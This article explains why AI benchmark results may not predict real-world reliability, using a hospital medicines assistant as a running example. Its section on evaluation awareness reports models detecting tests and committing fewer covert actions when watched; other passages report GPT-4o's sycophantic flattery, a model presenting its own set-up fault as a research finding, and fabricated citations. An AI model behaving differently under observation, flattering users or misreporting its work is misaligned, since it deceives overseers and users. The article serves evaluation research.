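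However, five runs are too few to show directly what would happen in 60. A question that the assistant gets right 95% of the time will pass five runs in a row about 77% of the time, but 60 in a row less than 5% of the time. A prediction based only on its five passes would be 60 out of 60. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) instead estimates how success rates are distributed across all the tasks in a test, and uses that distribution to predict repeated success. With ten runs per task, this reduced the average error in predicting 60 straight successes from about 12 percentage points to about 5. The method helps less when testers have already run each task as often as they need to. In that case, the simple calculation was more accurate on two of the three datasets.

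### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Some wrong answers are only incomplete, but others could injure a patient. Suppose a senior pharmacist reviews all 300 answers and finds none dangerous. The observed rate of dangerous answers is zero, but the true rate for questions of the same kind could be higher.

If the true rate of dangerous answers is p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

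(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By this rule, known as the rule of three, the bound for 300 answers is 1%, so the clean result is compatible with up to 100 dangerous answers per 10,000 questions. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 answers with none dangerous. If one were dangerous, the hospital would need about 47,000 in total. At five minutes per answer, checking 30,000 would take a pharmacist 2,500 hours.

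Clustering weakens the bound, just as it widens the interval. If failures clustered so strongly that the 300 questions gave only as much information as 66 independent ones, the bound would be about 4.5%. The rule also doesn't measure how bad a dangerous answer would be, which matters as much as the rate when the hospital decides whether to accept the risk.

Engineers met the same difficulty in conventional software. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, but trying all 2⁵⁴ would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing could show that a program had bugs but never that it had none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that this has exceptions, since a tester can try every input if there are few enough. A tester can't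 do that with the assistant, because there is no end to the questions people can type, and it may answer the same question differently tomorrow.

Dijkstra's solution was to examine the program's structure instead of treating it as a black box. This is hard with a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than from steps that a programmer wrote.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test aircraft systems that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Extrapolating from the rate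 at which programmers found and fixed bugs did not help. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make it reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the point in terms of odds. If software has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no earlier reason to trust or distrust it, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

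t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has even odds of running as long again without a failure. By the same reasoning, if a hospital has seen 300 answers without a dangerous one, the odds are about even that the next 300 will also be free of them. A much stronger claim needs strong evidence from elsewhere, such as the maker's record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini found that such a record usually adds little, because it is short and nobody can say how similar the products are.

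Hospitals do not need their software to meet aviation standards, and an AI system can answer 30,000 questions far faster than a person can check them. Littlewood and Strigini's later view, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), is more relevant here. They rejected the idea that their earlier paper had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could establish. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, they wrote, but the doubt now concerned whether the testing equipment and the judge of the results could be trusted. If the hospital used an AI grader that missed 40% of dangerous answers, a clean result on 30,000 questions would support an upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers of about 1 in 6,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

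### Predicting failures nobody has seen

Several groups have tried to estimate how likely rare failures are before they happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a question that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one on another attempt. They call the chance of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability. Even when every answer in a test was harmless, the test can show which questions were most likely to produce a harmful one.

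They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores in the test. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme scores should follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one question in n exceeds, and a and b are constants fitted to the ten scores. With a test of 900 questions, extending the line gives a forecast for the worst question among, say, 90,000.

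Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the worst question's elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but they are a poor basis for promising that a rate is below 1 in 10,000.

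The method assumes that the test questions and the forecast questions come from the same distribution, and that the ten worst questions in a small test already follow the pattern of the extremes. If one unusual kind of question produces most of the dangerous answers and the test contains none of that kind, the line will not account for those answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. In mathematics questions generated from templates, the names and places made little difference, but many failures occurred at a few values of certain numbers. A medicines assistant, for example, might go wrong mostly on one range of body weights.

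The hospital would also have trouble getting the elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated them from the model's internal word probabilities, which the maker of a finished product may not reveal. Without those, the hospital would have to ask every question hundreds or thousands of times.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that requires even more access. The method alters the model to make the failure common, measures the failure rate there, and uses the result to estimate the rate in the unaltered model. This assumes that the failure rate changes in a regular way as the alteration weakens, and the paper warns that a straight-line fit breaks down just outside the range of data it was fitted to. Because the method requires altering the model, a developer could use it but a hospital buying a finished product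 could not.

### What one failure proves

If the pharmacists confirm that even one answer was dangerous, that proves the assistant can give dangerous answers, but safe answers can't prove the opposite, however many there are.

A clean test result can be strong evidence about how often a system produces harmful outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) distinguishes this question from whether the system can produce them at all. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with half the harm rate of the other, and calculates how far a result should shift the odds between them. By that method, 300 safe answers multiply the odds of a 0.5% rate relative to a 1% rate by about 4.5. But they raise the odds of a rate of 1 in 20,000 relative to 1 in 10,000 by only about 1.5%. The hospital's test is therefore informative about dangers that would occur every hundred questions or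 so, but it provides almost no evidence about much rarer ones.

The asymmetry takes a different form in tests of capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set lower bounds on capability but not upper ones. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a model that fails may do so because the testers haven't found the right way to get the best out of it. In one early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

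If the medicines assistant gets a question about kidney disease wrong, that is weak evidence that the underlying model lacks the knowledge, because different instructions might produce the right answer. It does prove that the product, as installed, can get such a question wrong. A hospital deciding whether to install the product needs to know whether it makes such errors, while a government worried about misuse needs to know what a determined user could make the model do.

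Barnett and Thiergart may go too far in treating a failed search for a capability as weak evidence in general, because the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the capability if it existed. In Kaur's example, a procedure produces harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. But these rates are invented, and anyone who had to justify them would face Barnett and Thiergart's objection that testers have no principled way of telling how much capability they have missed.

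### Different descriptions of the same passes

A larger sample or a better interval would not solve one remaining problem. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why observations of green emeralds should support the claim that all emeralds are green. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things that people examine before some future date and find green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The claims that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for the first emerald examined after that date.

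As Reynolds argues, benchmarks raise the same problem even without invented words. Passing a legal test may show general legal reasoning, an ability to answer questions about a supplied text, or familiarity with the kind of sources the questions came from. All three explanations may fit every scored answer and still support different predictions about how the AI would handle a request that requires finding the current law.

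The medicines assistant's passes also fit several descriptions. It may answer questions about stocked medicines correctly in general, only when a well-known website states the answer plainly, or only when the medicine was already on the market when the model's training ended. The last description resembles grue because it depends on a date, but it is an ordinary possibility for an AI system. If every test question concerned an established medicine with a good web page, 30,000 more questions of the same kind would shrink the margin of error but would not show which of the three descriptions is correct.

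Goodman's answer was that people should prefer descriptions with a record of successful use in past predictions, and "green" has a much better record than "grue". This gives less guidance for AI systems, which change quickly and may fail in ways that people do not. Reynolds asks evaluators to state which description they are extending to new cases and to vary the features that might make it fail, but does not offer a general solution. The pharmacists could include medicines launched last month, and others whose recommended dose has changed while a popular website still gives the old one.

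## Why test results may not represent production

A clean test with many questions supports a prediction about questions of the same kind, asked of the same system in the same way. In production, staff may ask other kinds of questions, the maker may have changed the assistant since the test, and the underlying model may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

### A different mix of questions

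Even if hand marking had confirmed all 291 passes, the test might not represent production. The pharmacists wrote four routine questions for every complex one, but nobody has checked whether staff ask them in that ratio. The real questions may well be harder on average, because a nurse who knows the usual dose of a common antibiotic has no reason to look it up.

If the hospital knows the real mix, it can reweight the result:

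expected rate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where each w is a question type's share of production and each a is the assistant's accuracy on that type. If half of the real questions are complex, the expected rate is 0.5 × 99.2% + 0.5 × 88.3%, or about 93.8%. The share of wrong answers has doubled, from 3% to just over 6%, although the assistant is exactly the same. The margin of error widens too, because half of the weight now rests on only 60 questions. The standard error goes from about one percentage point to about two.

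This calculation holds only if the assistant is as accurate on each type in production as it was in the test, and if the test includes every type that staff ask about.

Accuracy on the same type of question can easily differ between the test and production. The pharmacists' complex questions give the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines in full sentences. A nurse in a hurry may leave out the weight, abbreviate the drug names or ask the question ten messages into a conversation about something else. If accuracy on complex questions fell to 80% as a result, the expected overall accuracy would be about 90%, and reweighting the original scores would not have predicted that figure.

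The pharmacists could divide the 60 complex questions into narrower types, such as those with and without the patient's weight, but six types would leave only ten questions in each. Even if the assistant passed all ten questions of one type, the 95% interval for its pass rate would extend down to 72%.

Cleaning up a test set can also make a type of question easier than it is in real life. ImageNet's makers had several workers label each image and threw out the labels on which the workers disagreed. Freiesleben and Zezulka list this filter as a possible source of bias, since it favours images that are easy to agree on. The pharmacists would be applying the same filter if they dropped every question on which two of them gave different answers, and those may be the questions a nurse most wants help with.

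### Questions nobody tested

Now suppose a tenth of production questions are of a kind the pharmacists never tested, such as whether a patient can take a herbal supplement with a prescribed medicine. Half of the rest are routine and half are complex.

| Type of question | Share of the test | Share of production | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 45% | 99.2% |
| Complex | 20% | 45% | 88.3% |
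| Never tested | 0% | 10% | Unknown |

The tested question types contribute 0.9 × 93.75%, or 84.4 percentage points, to the overall rate of correct answers. The untested tenth could add zero to ten points, depending on how many of those questions the assistant answers correctly. The test result is therefore consistent with any overall rate from 84.4% to 94.4%.

In general, if R is the expected rate on the tested types and u is the untested share, the overall rate lies between

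(1 − u)R and (1 − u)R + u

The range is always u wide. The pharmacists could write 10,000 more routine and complex questions and know R almost exactly, and the range would still be ten points wide. Neither end is likely. Someone who assumes the assistant would get at least 70% of the supplement questions right can raise the lower end to 91.4%, but that improvement comes entirely from the assumption.

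The pharmacists can't discover the missing type by studying their 300 questions, because those include only types that somebody thought of. The score would be 97% whether questions of untested types made up none of production or half of it. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly argue that nobody can directly test the standard statistical assumption that test cases are independent draws from a single distribution. The assumption therefore serves as a guideline for collecting data and as a limit on the population that an estimate covers.

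Before the assistant is installed, the best source of information about the gaps may be the record of calls to the hospital pharmacy's enquiry line. That record would still be biased, because staff probably phone about problems they find difficult and would type many smaller questions into a chat box.

### A system that changes after the test

The maker of the assistant can replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions, rebuild the search index or move everything to different servers without changing the product's name, and it might not tell the hospital. Some makers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which helps, but the web pages the assistant searches can still change.

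On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update had passed its tests but went wrong in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

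OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run before release, looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. Some expert testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* notes that they were asked to focus on tone and style, with no explicit mention of sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later concluded that its offline evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to catch the problem.

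Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that a combination of changes in the update may have made the model sycophantic. The changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial individually.

The medicines test would probably have missed this as well. A pharmacist writing a test question asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult. A nurse might instead type, "Six grams a day is fine, isn't it?" A sycophantic assistant could answer the pharmacist correctly but agree with the nurse, even though six grams a day is an overdose.

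Quality can also fall when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software and servers that ran its Claude models in August and September of that year. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine load-balancing change. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

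The hospital's obvious protection is to rerun the same 300 questions regularly. Only the questions whose results changed help show whether the assistant has changed. Suppose a rerun gives 282 passes instead of 291, with 12 questions going from pass to fail and three from fail to pass. If the assistant had not changed, each of those 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Fifteen tosses split 12 to 3, or more unevenly, only about 3.5% of the time. That is decent evidence of a real decline, but a hospital that ran the check every week and investigated every result with a probability under 5% should expect as many as two or three false alarms a year.

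The rerun would miss smaller faults. A fault in 0.8% of requests would affect two or three of the 300 questions on average, and the assistant might still answer those correctly. The rerun would also miss a fault that lasts a few hours unless the two overlapped.

### Behaviour that changes under test

Evaluation awareness means that a model detects it is being tested. This matters mainly if it changes the model's behavior. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in production.

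Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models detect tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one random test and one random real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 0.83 score is more likely to understate than overstate what current models can do.

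Detecting a test can also change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) examined covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation. The study found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent and that unawareness made them more frequent. Developers now discuss evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about how they tested a new model.

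None of this shows that most test scores are inflated. A model that labels a prompt artificial may still give the answer it would have given otherwise, and the evidence of changed behaviour mainly concerns rule-breaking and deception, which a model can avoid when it recognises a test. Recognising a test can't supply a missing fact, such as a drug dose, but it might lead an assistant to search more thoroughly or admit uncertainty more readily.

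A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and the hospital may not be able to see the model's reasoning at all, so seeing no sign of recognition is not reassuring either.

To check whether their exam-style questions represent real use, the pharmacists can take 100 questions that staff typed, remove the patients' details and put each to the assistant twice, once as typed and once rewritten as a tidy exam question. If the tidy versions get better answers, the reason might be evaluation awareness or just clearer wording. The hospital would need more experiments to tell which, but in either case it would know that its exam-style questions make the assistant look better than it is in real use.

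### Scores compared with real work

Researchers have started to compare benchmark scores with performance on paid work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

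GPT-6 Astra produced a competent-looking but flawed result when it ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its own set-up. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than on jobs that required judgement. Benchmarks tend to consist of clearly defined jobs because those are easier to grade.

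In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results. Leading on benchmarks therefore did not guarantee that a model could do the organisation's work well enough.

The tasks come from a single research organisation, so models may do better or worse in other workplaces. The averages are also a poor measure of what share of Epoch's work AI can do. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually completed it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that job. Removing solved tasks makes models look further from replacing people than they are.

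The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It consists of 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. Its main measure is the share of projects on which that work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a share of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began. Fable 5 has since had successors, so the current figure is probably higher.

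An earlier result for the same model had a gap like the hospital's untested tenth. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a rate of 16.1%, based on only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the testing was complete. Fable 5's rate on all 240 could have been anywhere from 14.6%, if it had failed all 22 missing projects, to almost 24%, if it had passed them all. Even the lowest rate would have been well above any other model's, so Fable 5 would have ranked first either way.

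### When rankings carry over and scores do not

That last result illustrates the best defence of benchmarks, which is that test scores may still rank models correctly even when they don't match how well the models will do elsewhere.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, is the leading proponent of this argument. He thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken, though not beyond repair, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). But in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Absolute scores don't carry over even between similar datasets, but rankings do to a surprising degree.

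Most of the historical evidence for this comes from ImageNet. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set in 2019, models scored lower on the new version but ranked in the same order. The drop was smaller for newer and better models. It should have grown over time if researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, so Recht and colleagues attributed it to small differences in how the two sets of images were collected.

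Later work changed the images much more. The ImageNot dataset matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as its makers could manage. Researchers trained six important ImageNet-era methods on it from scratch, and Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the methods improved on one another by about as much as they had on ImageNet. They also mention that the gains from one model to the next shrank when experts allowed each image to have several correct labels. Two models may therefore keep their order under new conditions even if the gap between them changes.

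In several recent results, scores shifted while rankings stayed mostly the same. Xiao and Cheng found that contamination raised scores without changing the rankings much. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar after Epoch AI corrected or removed those problems. The Decoder reports that AI judges put the new models in the right order on the Remote Labor Index, but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human judges did.

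It is less clear whether the pattern holds when language models are tested on different tasks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found that rankings on one benchmark poorly predicted rankings on another. Developers train their models on different material, and a weaker model may have been trained more for a particular kind of test. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same task-specific training before each test, the rankings agreed much more closely. One number per model and one per benchmark then accounted for nearly all the scores.

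That elegant result would help a developer find out which model has the most potential after training for this task. The hospital, however, is buying a finished product with whatever preparation its maker gave it, so it needs to compare the products as they are.

In rankings that combine many tasks, adding weak models can also change which of two stronger models ranks higher, a problem Hardt compares to those of voting systems. Suppose model A comes first and model B second on two tasks, and they swap places on a third. Adding up their places gives A a total of 4 and B a total of 5, so A is ahead. Suppose two weak models then join the ranking, beating A but not B on the third task and trailing both on the others. A drops to fourth on the third task and its total rises to 6, which puts B ahead even though neither A nor B has changed.

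Even with only two question types, a different mix can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival assistant passed 230 of the routine questions and 57 of the complex ones. It would score 95.7% on the pharmacists' test, below the first assistant's 97%. If half of the real questions were complex, the rival would score 95.4% and the first assistant 93.8%.

When a test ranking also holds in production, it supports the claim that one assistant will do better than another, which is useful for tracking progress or drawing up a shortlist. It does not show whether the better assistant is good enough, or provide an estimate of how many wrong answers staff will receive.

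Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, describes these as two uses of the same score. A benchmark used as a compass only has to point researchers in the right direction, and a mistake usually wastes a round of training. A benchmark used as a certificate has to show that a system is ready for use, and a mistake usually harms people who had no say in the test. Koyejo adds that regulators often need a certificate before release, while a buyer can try a product before committing to it. The hospital, as a buyer, can run such a trial.

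### Sampling and replaying real questions

A trial on a few wards would give the hospital a log of real questions and answers. If the pharmacists draw 300 of these at random and mark them by hand, they measure the assistant's accuracy in production without reweighting. Marking them takes 25 hours at five minutes an answer. The result applies to the wards and weeks of the trial, so a trial confined to adult surgery would give little information about the children's ward.

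A random sample is also the best way to look for types of question that nobody tested. If a type makes up 1% of the real questions, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. The sample can also be used to estimate the total share of untested questions. If ten questions in a sample of 100 fall outside the pharmacists' two types, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 5.5% to 17%. The pharmacists can then write test questions of the new types, or exclude those types from what they promise the staff about the assistant.

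When the maker announces a new version, the hospital can use the log again by running last month's questions through the new version before anyone relies on its answers. Pharmacists need to read only the pairs in which the old and new answers differ in substance, which may be a small fraction of the total. This comparison helps show what the update has changed, using questions that still contain the abbreviations and leading phrases a test writer would have removed.

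A replay can't reproduce a conversation, though, because a nurse's second message responded to the old version's first answer and might make no sense after a different one. Pharmacists who read only the differences will also miss any question that both versions get wrong. And the questions may contain patients' details, so the hospital needs permission to store them and send them to the maker again.

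### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version while the others keep the old one. A serious failure then affects fewer people, and the hospital can switch back. For a fair comparison, the hospital should assign staff to versions at random, because enthusiastic volunteers would ask different questions from the rest of the staff.

Staged release limits damage better than it measures small changes. If an update raised the share of wrong answers from 6% to 8%, a month with 10,000 questions would have 200 more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, the pharmacists would need to mark about 2,500 answers from each version, which would take more than 400 hours.

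Monitoring continues after the release and usually combines user complaints with an automatic check of every answer. Neither method finds all the errors, and the AI judge in *Catching One in Five* missed most of the failure patterns. The hospital can still get a fair estimate of how many errors there are if people also check some of the answers that neither method flagged.

Suppose the monitor flags 200 of a month's 10,000 answers, and pharmacists find that 120 of those are wrong. They also check a random 200 of the 9,800 unflagged answers and find ten wrong, or 5%. At that rate, about 490 unflagged answers are wrong, which brings the total to about 610, an error rate of 6.1%. A hospital that counted only the confirmed alarms would have reported 1.2%. The 6.1% estimate is rough because it is based on only ten errors in the unflagged sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from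 about 4% to 10%.

### When production data mislead

Somebody has to decide what goes into records of real use, even though they seem more trustworthy than an artificial test. A log of questions and answers does not show which answers are correct. Companies often rely on users' reactions instead, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, which record whether a person liked an answer. A nurse can click the button on a wrong dose without knowing it is wrong.

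Such reactions contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the update included an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. More data of the same kind would not have helped, since ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count.

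*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in automated driving. Companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report their mileage and every disengagement, meaning each time the automated system gave up control. People have used these reports to rank the companies. But the companies chose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, so a low rate of disengagements might mean a better system or just easier roads. The reports also left out testing on private tracks and in simulation, and some driving in other states.

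Federal crash reports have different gaps. They may be incomplete or unverified at first, several may describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others. The reports also omit the distance driven, so a company with ten times as many cars on the road can report more crashes even if its cars are safer.

Crash counts are much more informative when they are considered relative to miles driven. One study compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of Waymo's driverless operation with estimates for human drivers. The more closely the two match in location, type of road and driving conditions, the better such a comparison is. The study also relied on mileage data from Waymo, which had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues see a general tension here, because the organisation with the best data is often the least independent. They would let it do the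 analysis, since often nobody else could, but would require it to disclose its definitions and methods and let others check the work.

The hospital could make all of these mistakes with its own incident reports. Suppose that in one month the surgical ward reports 12 wrong answers and the children's ward reports four. The surgical ward looks worse, but its staff asked 6,000 questions and the children's ward staff asked only 1,000. Per 1,000 questions, the children's ward looks worse, with four reports to the surgical ward's two. Then a pharmacist discovers that nurses on the children's ward report half of the wrong answers, while surgical staff report a tenth. The true error rates are therefore 0.8% on the children's ward and 2% on the surgical ward, which reverses the order again.

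Staff also adapt to the assistant. If it handles questions about children badly, nurses may stop asking them, and the error rate in the log will fall even though the assistant hasn't improved. If the hospital later adds a children's ward whose nurses haven't learned to avoid those questions, the rate will go back up.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of the conditions under which operational data can support a comparison. It starts from the claim someone wants to make and works back to the data. It must define the capability in question, the number of opportunities for failure, the conditions of use, how events get into the record, and who has access to the data and chooses the comparison. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it on a real system.

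Its most practical advice is that a buyer should decide what to record before the system goes into use, because some information cannot be recovered later. For the medicines assistant, that would mean logging every question, whether or not anyone complains about the answer, along with the ward it came from, the version that answered it and the web pages the assistant opened.

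## What a citation check shows, and why it does not show that the source is true

The hospital gave no marks for the web pages the medicines assistant cites, so the assistant's score does not cover them. A nurse who sees a link to an official-looking page may still take it as proof of the answer, and the hospital may want to tell its staff that the answers are well cited.

The phrase "citation check" covers four different questions. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three of them: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. According to the paper, the usual display of citations often shows only whether the source exists, and sometimes not reliably. The fourth question is whether what the source says is true.

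| Question | How to test it | Who or what can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open the link, or look up the title in a database | A program |
| Does it support the sentence? | Compare the sentence with the page | A person or an AI model |
| Is it suitable for the subject? | Compare the kind of page with a standard for that subject | Experts set the standard, and a person or an AI model applies it |
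| Is its statement true? | Compare the statement with evidence from outside the page | An expert with other sources, data or correction records |

### Whether the source exists

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks up a reference's title in bibliographic databases and then on the open web. It accepts the reference if the closest match is more than 90% similar. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the share that did not exist ranged from 14% to 95%, depending on the model. The models composed these references rather than looking them up.

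Models that search give far fewer citations that lead to no record. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three open models ten biomedical search tools and asked them research questions that scientists have not yet settled. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations led to no record. The rate was highest for GLM-5.1, at about 15% of its citations. Most of these were clinical trial registration numbers that the model had supplied from its training instead of looking them up.

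A failed lookup doesn't prove that the model invented the source. Jeong's first count of fabricated citations was more than ten times too high because the databases had rejected requests that came too quickly, and the program recorded those sources as missing. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 references in published papers. A team of 16 people spent about a month checking them and found that only 739 were invalid.

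Other sources did exist but have since disappeared. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited an American national climate assessment at a government web address that had closed months earlier. The source was excellent, but the user could not read it. Across the ten models tested, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations led to pages that nobody could open. If the hospital runs this check, its program should separately record pages that are gone, pages that block automated visitors and pages that never existed, because the assistant invented only the last kind.

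### Whether the source supports the sentence

One of the models in Jeong's test wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective, and cited an article by its number in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The number was real, but it belonged to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine. The 91% was roughly correct and the model named the right trial in its text, so the only error was the PubMed number. A program that checks whether sources exist would have passed this citation.

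Finding such cases requires comparing the sentence with the source. Jeong used an AI judge to do this from each article's title and abstract, and it classified 15.9% of the real citations as not supporting their claims. A second judge from a different developer classified 10.6% this way. People without medical expertise checked a small sample and flagged fewer citations than the AI judges did. An AI check of 149 full texts gave a rate of 16.1%. No medical experts have checked the verdicts yet, so the true rate could well lie outside the range between the two judges' figures.

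The result also depends on how strict the judge is. Many articles supported a claim only in part, and Jeong did not count these as failures. The paper gives their share as 46.7% in a table and 28.1% in the text. Counting them as failures would raise the failure rate for the same citations from 16% to 63% or 44%, depending on which share is used.

Jeong also had an AI model write reference answers for these questions. Nearly all of their citations led to real articles, but about 74% of the articles did not support the claims they were cited for. Jeong therefore did not use those citations as an answer key. Using them would have penalised models for citing better articles.

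*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write long reports with links. A program matched each sentence with its link, and AI judges then compared the sentence with the linked page. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the judges found that the page supported the sentence in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of pages were on topic, but the judges found support for the sentence in only 48% of cases.

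Onweller and colleagues call this last score "Fact Check" and describe it as factual accuracy. The name is misleading, because the judge compares the sentence only with the cited page. A false sentence passes if the page contains the same error. The judge also fails true sentences that the page doesn't cover.

The scoring rule may also make the models look worse than they are. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program treats it as the source for all the preceding sentences that have no link of their own. If the link was meant to cover only the last sentence, the others would fail the check. This could explain some of the low scores, but probably not the differences between models, since the same rule applied to all of them.

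More searching did not help. Onweller and colleagues tested two models with limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool uses per report. At the highest limit, GPT-5.4's support score had fallen from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. The size of the effect is uncertain because they tested only two models, but the result is a good reason not to treat a long list of links as a sign of quality.

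Earlier results from medicine look similar. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced SourceCheckup, which splits answers into statements and checks each against its source. They used it on 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers had at least one such statement. Doctors who independently checked some of SourceCheckup's verdicts largely agreed with them.

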